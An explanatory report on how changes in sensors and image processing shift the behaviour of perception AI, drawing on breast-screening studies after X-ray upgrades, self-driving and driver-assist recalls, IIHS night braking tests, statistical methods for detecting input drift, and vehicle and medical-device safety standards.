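Kheiron then set separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 for the old one and 0.4319 for the new one. The researchers tested these thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them.

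| | Recall rate | Cancers caught, of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplier's threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, a threshold for each version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The new thresholds removed 16,033 recalls but lost 21 cancer detections, about 760 fewer recalls for each detection lost. As in the earlier example with two overlapping classes, moving the threshold undid much of the harm. The shift affected so many healthy women because fewer than 1 in 100 of those screened had cancer, so nearly all the scores pushed over the threshold belonged to healthy women. The AUC was calculated for both software versions together, so the upgrade may also have made the ranking slightly worse without this being visible in the result.

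The human service found all 303 cancers, so they can't show whether Mia would have caught any that the service missed. To test that, the researchers used 138 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening visits. With the new thresholds, Mia flagged 47 of them, including all three that specialists judged clearly visible on the earlier images. A program that flagged 13% of women at random would have flagged about 18. Mia's recall rate was still more than twice the first reader's and above the 9% that British standards accept for a whole service, so the researchers recommended using it alongside human readers.

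### A newer scanner in England

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested a Google program on the same two Hologic models. Their stored images came from 115,973 women at five services, most of them screened in 2015 and 2016. The program recalled 6.3% of 77,840 women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of 4,692 women imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Its performance was otherwise much the same across scanners from three manufacturers.

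Two programs from separate developers recalled unusually many women on the same scanner model, so a quirk of one program is a less likely explanation. But the English comparison is weaker than the Scottish one because the two scanners imaged different women and the services used different mixes of equipment. Some of the gap could come from the patients or the services.

The program then ran on new images at 12 sites of two London services between November 2023 and February 2024, again without affecting care. Kelly and colleagues had chosen the thresholds using data from about 2016. After roughly two weeks they found the recall rates too high and raised the thresholds.

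| | Service 1, AI | Service 1, first reader | Service 2, AI | Service 2, first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The aim was to bring the program within 2 percentage points of the first reader. It barely met that target at the first service, and at the second it remained 5.3 points above the reader. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, though the new ones included only 73 cancers.

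The London results cannot separate the effect of the newer scanner from the effects of other changes. Eight years passed between the data used to set the thresholds and the live test. Kelly and colleagues report that, over that time, the newer scanner had come into use, the mix of patients had changed, and human readers had become more selective, especially at the second service. Cancer was also more common among the women screened after the adjustment than among those screened before it, and recall rates varied a lot from week to week.

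By 2023, the human readers had become better at clearing healthy women, while the program had become worse at it. If the women screened that year had simply had more suspicious-looking images, the readers should have recalled more of them too. The difference suggests that something in the images affects software more than people, but the readers may also have changed their habits for unrelated reasons. The recall rate rose from 6.3% to 10.9%, an increase of 73%, so Kelly and colleagues overstate the rise when they write that a change of machine type doubled the rate.

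They expect that adjusting the threshold can compensate for moderate drift, but that a substantial change in how machines acquire images may require retraining. This agrees with the theory, since adjusting a threshold can't correct errors in how the model ranks images.

### From X-rays to colour cameras

These mammography studies are relevant to cars because an X-ray machine's software, like a car camera's ISP, can change contrast, sharpness and noise. The Scottish upgrade shows that a routine change of this kind can greatly shift a network's scores while trained people keep reading the images as they did before. The studies provide no evidence about color shifts, such as reds turning slightly orange, because a mammogram has only one brightness value per pixel.

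The effect is unlikely to be the same size in cars. Radiographers position every breast in the same standard way, whereas a car's camera records the road in all weathers, and its developers usually train the network on more varied images. A car also has many frames in which to detect an object, while Mia scores each woman's images once. The direction may also differ. Mia's scores rose, which caused false alarms that anyone counting recalls could see. A camera change that lowered a detector's scores would cause missed objects, with no second reader to find them.

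### Two robotaxi recalls

Public evidence from driving consists mostly of reports on single incidents. In the United States, a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it. A recall here means a notice about a faulty product, and faulty software is usually fixed with an update.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. The bus's long, jointed shape does not seem to have prevented detection. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the system perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. The bus then moved into the taxi's lane, so that its rear section hid its front section, and began to slow down. The software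 treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the taxi braked too late.

The system detected the bus and both of its parts but mispredicted how they would move. In its longer statement, NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise traces the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the collision. The relevant change was in Cruise's own software, so the crash did not require a change in the sensors or the design of buses. The case is weak evidence that unfamiliar appearance causes accidents. Cruise updated all 300 affected systems within two days and reported no other collision from the same fault.

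Waymo's February 2024 recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a central turning lane. The wheels at the pickup's trailing end were turned to one side, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind mispredicted the pickup's motion and struck it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

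Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes a prediction error in Phoenix to the lasting mismatch between the directions in which a pickup and the truck towing it pointed. Pickups are familiar objects there, but this one was moving in an unusual way. The situation was so rare that it resembles an extreme input more than a mild shift, though it could also be called a distribution shift because software that predicts motion learns mostly from vehicles that travel the way they face.

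The second collision illustrates a risk that mild shifts also carry. All 444 recalled systems ran software with the same fault, so a situation that caused an error in one car could cause the same error in another. If a new car design causes errors in a detector, it will tend to cause them in every car that uses that detector.

### A Cybertruck displayed as a sedan

Tesla's Cybertruck is a much better example of a new design, with flat steel panels and a sloping cover over the bed. Daily Dot (2024) reported in June that one Cybertruck's display had drawn another Cybertruck ahead of it as an ordinary sedan, while showing a Dodge truck and a van correctly. The report is based on a single owner's post. One Reddit user suggested that the sloping cover looks like a sedan's rear window.

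The display shows that the software had detected a vehicle there, but not how the software had classified it, because a display can only draw the shapes its designers have given it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in 2020 that displays would soon show Teslas as their specific models instead of a generic sedan or SUV. If nobody had yet added a picture of the Cybertruck, the software would have had to draw another vehicle, even if it had recognised the truck.

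Even if the software did misclassify the truck as a sedan, that would not necessarily make its driving unsafe, because the label doesn't change the truck's measured position or speed. The error would matter more if the software also gave the truck a sedan's length, much as the detectors trained on German cars underestimated the length of larger American cars, or predicted that it would brake like a lighter car. The post provides no evidence about either.

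### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has tested changes in appearance directly. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. The cars had to brake by themselves. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a person's movements. The researchers also ran tests with no lighting at the crossing, with 10 lux, and with the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends.

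IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that cars hit a pedestrian dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it once, the Honda CR-V in 84% of its runs, and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. These are the average reductions in speed before impact for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped in time.

| Car and lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
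|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The clearest comparison is at 20 lux, where the Mazda lost 84% of its speed when the dummy wore plain black and none when strips were added to the same clothes. The Honda's loss of speed fell from 39% to none. The car, road, speed and lighting stayed the same within each comparison, so the clothing is the likely cause. In the dark, the Honda did not slow for any of the outfits, so that row can't be used to judge the effect of clothing.

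It is less clear how the strips caused this. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate segments instead of a whole person. Headlight glare is another possibility, but reflective material can't have this effect in general, since the Mazda braked harder for the reflective jacket than for black clothes in the dark. The researchers could measure only whether a car slowed, not whether its camera missed the dummy or its software detected it with too low a score to act on. Two of the three systems also used radar.

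The percentages are uncertain because each is based on only about four runs. That may be why the Honda braked less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10. The result for the strips is more convincing, because neither car responded to them at any light level. Real road workers usually wear strips on bright orange or yellow clothing, which the study did not test.

The strips make a pedestrian easier for a person to recognise, so this is a mild shift in appearance, yet it severely affected two systems and barely affected the third. The mismatch may lie between tests and streets. It is not a change over time, since reflective strips are older than any of these cars. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and in that test the CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, for braking at night. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage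 manufacturers to design their systems too narrowly.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Several American recalls from these two years involve software that misread the vehicle's surroundings. None of the recalls described here was attributed to a new vehicle design or a replaced sensor.

Rivian's recall of 24,214 electric trucks and SUVs in September 2025 comes closest. One of its SUVs was using hands-free highway assistance in stop-and-go traffic when it hit the vehicle ahead at 6 miles per hour. NHTSA (2025) summarised the defect as software that may fail to identify a lead vehicle correctly. Rivian's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), attributes the collision to a "misclassification" and describes the remedy as a change in how the software classifies objects in extremely rare circumstances. It does not identify the kind of vehicle struck and leaves the space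 for the cause blank. The vehicle may have had an unfamiliar design, or it may have been an ordinary vehicle so close to the camera that only part of it was visible.

Volvo Trucks recalled 4,887 trucks because their high beams might stay on in front of oncoming traffic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V804* (2026), the front camera's image-detection algorithm could misidentify certain vehicles, and tests in October 2025 showed that it missed some motorcycles. Volvo knew of no accidents or complaints. Nothing in its account suggests that the motorcycles were new designs, and a system can fail on objects that were common when its developers trained it.

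The largest of these recalls covered 421,078 Hyundai vehicles in May 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a software error in the front cameras could make the cars brake too early, and Consumer Reports reports four rear-end crashes and four injuries. Hyundai estimated that about 1% of the vehicles had the defect, according to The Brake Report. Differences between individual cameras or in where people drive could explain this figure, but the estimate alone is not enough to tell which.

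WardsAuto describes the cause of a Ford recall of March 2026 as a problem with resets, which is an electronic fault and not a mismatch between new images and old ones. The fault might look like a perception problem because it appeared only in very specific surroundings and mostly in cities.

Waymo's recalls have other causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that set off again while school buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that cars slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop. Cars also drove into motorway construction zones, in some cases because they failed to recognise them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The most recent recall, from November 2026, concerns police officers' directions, according to The Daily Car News' *Waymo recalls robotaxis over software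 that struggles with police directions* (2026).

Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke from a fire, braked hard and tried to steer away. Thick smoke is close to an extreme input, and Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* reports that the company knew of only one such incident.

That recall also shows why the lack of cases involving mild shifts is weak evidence that they are harmless. When a car stops in the smoke at a fire, investigators can see at once what was unusual. If a camera update made a detector miss distant cars slightly more often, and one of those misses led to a crash, the crash would look like any other and nobody would have an obvious reason to suspect the update. Even when a company investigates, it may omit the cause from its public filing. Cruise and Waymo both entered "NR", for "not reported", in that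 field.

### Why driving has no comparable record

Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by insurers, drove three cars about 4,500 miles on ordinary roads to measure how well they display speed limits. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports the results.

| Car | Correct, by distance driven | Correct, by changes of speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
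| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The European rules use the first measure and require 90%. This measure makes the systems look better because a car gets credit for every mile it displays the right limit, even if it had to read only one sign. The Tesla had trouble with LED signs, possibly because their appearance was unfamiliar, but the systems also use map data, so not every error comes from the camera. Thatcham tested each car with only one configuration of camera and software. To measure the effect of a sensor change, it would have to repeat the drives with only the camera or its software changed.

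Such a comparison was possible in Scotland because the hospital kept every image along with the version of the software that produced it, and because Mia stayed the same while the X-ray machines changed. Without the version numbers, the researchers would have seen the jumps but not their cause. Driving software often changes too quickly for this kind of comparison. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days after the towed-pickup collisions, and Rivian had installed its new software on over 99% of the affected vehicles by the time it filed its recall report. If a camera update and a new detector arrive together, researchers can't separate their effects using records from the road.

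Screening also reveals whether the system was right, because human specialists read every mammogram anyway, and biopsies and later visits eventually show who had cancer. Nobody checks every frame that a car records, and most missed objects have no consequence that would reveal the miss. Collisions are too rare to be a good substitute. If collisions occur at random, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in their rate after a camera change would require about 1,600 collisions before the change and 1,800 after it, over equal distances. In screening, a recall rate that triples from 10% to 30% is visible within about a hundred women.

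The last difference is who has access to the data. The Aberdeen researchers worked with images held by the health service, and the supplier ran Mia on them without seeing which women had cancer. The company that builds a robotaxi system usually also holds all the data. Waymo explains in its recall report that it could identify the affected vehicles because it owns all of them and knows what software each one runs. It could therefore compare its detectors' output before and after a sensor change, but outside researchers would need its help to do so.

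## Monitoring for drift and checking systems after a change

A company that stores its fleet's images can check them for drift, a lasting change in their statistics, without waiting for collisions. Averaging many images can reveal a shift too small to see in one, because the random differences between images largely cancel out and the shift does not.

Suppose engineers reduce each image to one number, such as its average redness, and know that number's mean and standard deviation from long records. A recalibration then raises the mean by 0.2 standard deviations. An alarm for any single image more than 1.96 standard deviations from the old mean would flag 5% of images before the recalibration and 5.5% after it, a difference nobody would notice. The average of n independent images varies much less, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift in a two-sided test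 with a 5% false-alarm rate, the engineers need

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.2)² = 196

images. The 1.96 is the limit of the test, and the 0.84 is how far beyond that limit the shifted mean must lie for 80% of samples to cross it. If the old mean also comes from a limited sample, they need about 392 images from each period.

A camera records 196 frames in under seven seconds, but those frames show almost the same scene. If the correlation between successive frames is 0.99 and fades steadily as frames get further apart in time, 199 frames give engineers only as much information about the mean as one independent image. They would therefore need about 39,000 frames, or 22 minutes of video, to match 196 independent images. A test that treated all 39,000 frames as independent would raise a false alarm 89% of the time when nothing had changed.

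Weather and season create longer correlations. If the mean varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3, no amount of video from a single day can reliably reveal a shift of 0.2, and engineers need video from about 18 days. Collecting video from cars in different cities averages out the weather sooner, though the cars still share the season.

### Drift and harm

The one-number detector from the theory section shows that how easily a shift can be detected is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The detector's readings, with and without cars, have an overall standard deviation of about 2.24, so the offset of 0.5 is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. A test of the mean needs 157 independent images to detect it. The new car design causes somewhat more errors, but only one car in twenty has it, so it lowers the mean reading by only 0.06 and takes about 10,000 images to detect.

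In that example, the busier roads raise the mean as much as the recalibration does and set off the alarm about as quickly, but they don't change the detector's error rate. With enough data, a test will also detect shifts far too small to matter. An alarm is therefore a reason to label some recent images and measure the error rate. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a rare new design is causing no trouble.

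### Watching a stream

Most drift tests compare two fixed batches of images. If such a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and is run daily, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent runs is 79%. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that can run indefinitely with a fixed limit on false alarms.

Their method trains a small network to say which of two images is more recent. Each new image goes to the network together with an old image that it has not seen, in random order. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, and it is right half the time. After n pairs with S right answers, the test computes

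score = e^(tS) / (½ + ½e^t)^n

with t set to 1. The score works like a gambler's stake in a fair game. It starts at 1, and each right answer multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, so guessing leaves it unchanged on average. A theorem about fair games limits the chance that the score ever reaches 100 to 1%, and the system issues an alert at that point. After each pair, the network trains further on the new image, so it can learn to recognise a change that was absent from its original training data.

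Luo and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator, where an aircraft used an outboard camera to follow the centre line of a runway. To avoid correlated frames, they took one random image from each taxiing run. When the camera was slightly askew, as if something had knocked it, the alert came after 21.8 runs on average. The method detected the change in all 100 trials and raised no false alerts in another 100 trials with a straight camera. In a separate set of 300 trials without a shift, it raised two false alerts.

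As daylight turned to evening, the alert came after 14.5 runs on average. Two versions of an older stream test took 37 and 161 runs and missed the change in 1 and 34 of 100 trials, respectively. It takes at least 13 correct answers to reach a score of 100, so the network must have distinguished evening from daytime almost perfectly from the start.

Both changes were severe enough to make the aircraft run off the runway, so a single aircraft with a knocked camera could fail well before the alert. Luo and colleagues intend the method for gradual changes or for fleets that supply many runs at once. In one trial, they covered a real robot's docking target with one more white strip after each attempt. The alert came at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30.

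This version of the test has more trouble detecting milder shifts. With t at 1, the score tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. A network given only one number, shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, could be right at most 56% of the time, so the test would usually miss the shift however long it ran. Setting t to about 0.2 would keep the same limit on false alarms and detect the shift after roughly 700 pairs. A recalibration may be easier to detect from whole images, because a tint affects every pixel.

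### Pretrained models as monitors

An alternative is to measure how familiar each image is, using a large pretrained model that is separate from the car's own detector. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) compared four families of such models in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They passed the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, through each model and fitted a statistical description to the resulting features. A new image gets a low score if its features are improbable under that description.

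The table shows the share of changed images that the monitor accepts when its limit is set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The results are for the strongest combination overall, which used the image encoder of Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions.

| Change | Changed images missed |
|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% |
| Artificial lens flare | 5% |
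| Real rain | 35% |
| Real snow | 4% |
| Real hazards lying on the road | 16% |
| Objects inserted by an image generator | 2% |
| Streets in India | 0% |

The strength of a change seems to matter more than its kind. The monitor missed more images with real hazards than images with dense fog, although unknown objects are usually considered the more extreme shift. It missed few images with inserted objects, perhaps partly because the image generator left traces in them.

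Light fog is the closest of these tests to a mild shift, and the other leading combinations missed between 42% and 92% of it. The worst results came from DINOv2, a model family that had performed well under changed camera settings in the rephotographing experiments. Features that barely change in fog may help a model recognise objects but make the fog harder to detect.

Other methods can detect one kind of change well but miss nearly all cases of another. GradNorm, which uses the driving network's gradients, missed 6% of images with dense fog but 94% of those with inserted objects.

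Even a weak monitor can help detect drift if you count its flags over many images. The best combination flags 64% of images with light fog and 5% of ordinary ones, so 20 independent images are enough to tell light fog from ordinary conditions. The out-of-distribution (OOD) detector in the earlier example, whose flag rate rose from 5% to 13% after a mild shift, would need fewer than 100 images to detect that shift.

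Keser and colleagues also tested whether networks make more errors on unfamiliar images. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on the Indian images. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised one network's mean intersection over union (IoU) from 43.6 to 49.4, and the other two gained 4 to 5 points. Familiarity therefore carries some information about errors, but the gain is modest given that it required discarding three-quarters of the images, which a moving car can't do. At the usual limit, the monitor would also have flagged every Indian image, including those the networks handled best.

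### Planned and unplanned changes

In *Handling change during operation*, Gadd writes that change in driving is predictable to some extent but often unpredictable, and lists internal settings among the sources of change. A recalibration is one of the more predictable changes because it is scheduled. The team responsible can check its effect beforehand and doesn't have to distinguish a small shift from ordinary variation in traffic.

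A colour chart is the quickest check. Photographing it under the same lamp before and after the recalibration shows the change directly. In the earlier worked example, two photographs would be enough to reveal the blue-green tint on grey, rather than 196. However, the chart does not show how the detector responds.

To check the effect of a change, the team can replay a fixed test set with the old and new settings, as suggested earlier for raw driving footage. With the one-number detector and an offset of 0.5, replaying 1,000 images changes about 30 answers, of which 22 are new errors and 8 are corrections. The team can find those 30 without labels and then look only at them. Reliably detecting the rise in the error rate takes about 1,300 replayed scenes, or about 2,400 labelled images from each period if the scenes differ before and after the change.

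If the scores have shifted but still rank images well, the team can adjust the operating threshold before release. The breast-screening researchers did this only afterwards. If a camera has been replaced, the team can also convert the new camera's images to resemble the old camera's, as PreFixer does. In either case, the team should log the date and version of every change, since the Scottish study depended on such records.

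Developers of a detector have no such date of their own for a new car model, but its arrival is rarely a surprise. Manufacturers announce launches months ahead, and registration figures show how fast a model spreads. If a model takes 2% of new registrations in a country where a fifteenth of all cars are replaced each year, it makes up about one car in 750 after a year. That is too few to move a fleet-wide average, but the slow spread leaves time to photograph the model, run the detector on the pictures and add them to the training data. Developers can start with the models that have unusual shapes and high expected sales.

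Some changes have no known date and follow no schedule, such as a lens slowly clouding over or a mounting working loose. They are the main reason for continuous monitoring. Hodge and colleagues add that a monitor needs an update strategy, which sets out in advance how the system immediately responds to an alert, how engineers assess the alert and how they correct its cause.

### Calibrating while driving

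Some vehicles now correct drift in camera orientation by themselves. According to Rivian's *An Update to Gen 2 Cameras*, the company's second-generation vehicles continuously correct small changes caused by temperature or mechanical movement. They align the cameras with one another while stopped, for example at a traffic light, and with the direction of travel at speeds between 5 and 70 miles per hour. A new vehicle needs 15 to 60 minutes of mixed driving to complete its first calibration on the road.

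Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, measures the alignment between cameras and LiDAR. Before each mission, its staff place checkerboards around the vehicle and calibrate the sensors against them. On the road, the long-range detection network also estimates errors in pitch (the up-down angle) and yaw (the left-right angle), as Aurora's *Continuous real-time sensor recalibration* (2023) explains. Engineers trained the network to predict known errors that they had added to well-calibrated data. When they misaligned a LiDAR artificially, the network measured the error in under a tenth of a second, to within 5% on average. It also outputs an uncertainty estimate, which rises when the view is blurred or featureless, and the system can then ignore the measurement.

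Aurora justifies the effort by saying that a few milliradians can shift an object by a full lane at several hundred metres. This somewhat overstates the effect. At 400 metres, shifting an object by a 3.7-metre lane takes an error of about 9 milliradians, or half a degree, while an error of 3 milliradians shifts it by 1.2 metres. But even 1.2 metres can put a stopped car on the wrong side of a lane marking.

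Training on misaligned data also improved detection on well-calibrated data. The detection score for pedestrians between 400 and 500 metres away rose by 69%, although the score for vehicles rose by only 1%. These are the company's own figures, and the test errors were artificial.

Both systems correct geometry, and neither company's account mentions colour. A camera that drifts towards orange still records lane edges and buildings in the right places, so an alignment check won't detect the drift. Geometry is also easier to check on the road, because the cameras and LiDAR detect the same objects and the car's direction of travel is known. Few objects on a road have a known exact colour under the current light. Automatic white balance only partly corrects colour drift.

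### Vehicle standards

For vehicles, the standard closest to this problem is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for instance because a system misperceives its surroundings. The current edition (ISO, 2022) lists a lack of robustness to "sensor input variations" as one cause of such hazards, and mentions the optical properties of a windscreen as a possible concern for cameras. The effects of a recalibration fall within the standard's scope.

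That edition of ISO 21448 added Clause 13, which covers the period after release. The standard's scope includes "activities during the operation phase, that are needed to achieve and maintain the SOTIF" (safety of the intended functionality). *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) states that the standard "requires the definition of a field monitoring process". *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how problems found in operation then go back into the safety analysis.

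The standard lets the manufacturer decide how much change is too much. ISO defines an acceptance criterion as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", and allows it to be qualitative or quantitative. Its quantitative example is one accident per X kilometres, with no value given for X. Such a criterion concerns accidents, so the manufacturer would have to work out how much shift in colour or detection scores it permits.

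Monitoring in practice can also focus on behaviour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes field monitoring meant to detect "deviations from expected safety behavior" in customers' cars with BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in certain conditions. Luo and colleagues give a reason to monitor the inputs too. Performance can stay steady as conditions drift, but then it can collapse.

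ISO is revising ISO 21448 and began a study of the working draft on 3 July 2026. The 2022 edition remains in force.

ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO (2024) published the first edition in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a form it uses to issue guidance before a full standard is ready. The document addresses the risk of unsafe behaviour "at the vehicle level", so a sensor change matters for its effect on the vehicle. UL Solutions' training for companies applying the document covers "which measures should be performed after deployment of AI systems".

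UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition in March 2023. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UL 4600 committee scheduled a meeting for 23 April 2026 on proposals that included an example safety case.

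UL 4600 centres on a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement define as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Whether a recalibration requires new evidence depends on the argument's assumptions about the camera. *Monitoring RAS operation*, the University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems, recommends identifying the assumptions that safety depends on and monitoring those that may stop being true. If the safety case includes a maximum colour error, the team can check a new camera against it, but if it rests only on the assumption that the camera works normally, the same change may pass without review.

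The scope of UL 4600, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

### Change control for medical devices

American rules for medical devices are more specific about changes. For most devices, a manufacturer must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". For the highest-risk devices, it must apply again before any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant, unless an exception applies.

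A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for such changes in advance. The plan describes each intended change, the tests and pass marks it must meet, and its risks and benefits (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). The manufacturer can then make the change without another application, as long as it follows the plan. The most recent version of this guidance is dated August 2025 (FDA, 2025). Some changes still require a new application under this version (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

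The 2024 text allows plans to cover new "makes, models, or versions" of an imaging system. In one hypothetical example, software that analyses photographs of skin lesions was validated with a single camera, and its plan permits other phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer tests two more phones, finds performance statistically equivalent to the original, and can release the update without a new application. Adding a heat-sensing camera would require a new application because the plan does not cover it.

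FDA gives no general figure for "significantly". Its examples use placeholders for the pass marks, such as a margin of z%, and leave each manufacturer to propose numbers for review. A smaller margin requires many more test photographs. If the skin software catches 90% of lesions, a manufacturer needs about 570 lesion photographs from each camera to show that a new camera loses no more than 5 percentage points, and about 3,500 from each to show that it loses no more than 2. These figures assume that the two cameras are equally good and that the manufacturer wants an 80% chance of passing.

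The rule applies to changes that a manufacturer makes to its own device, but the Scottish upgrade was to another company's X-ray machines. Under the American system, Mia's supplier could have listed new scanner versions in a plan and tested each one before hospitals used it. The supplier would still have needed to know that an upgrade was coming, or to detect it from the images.
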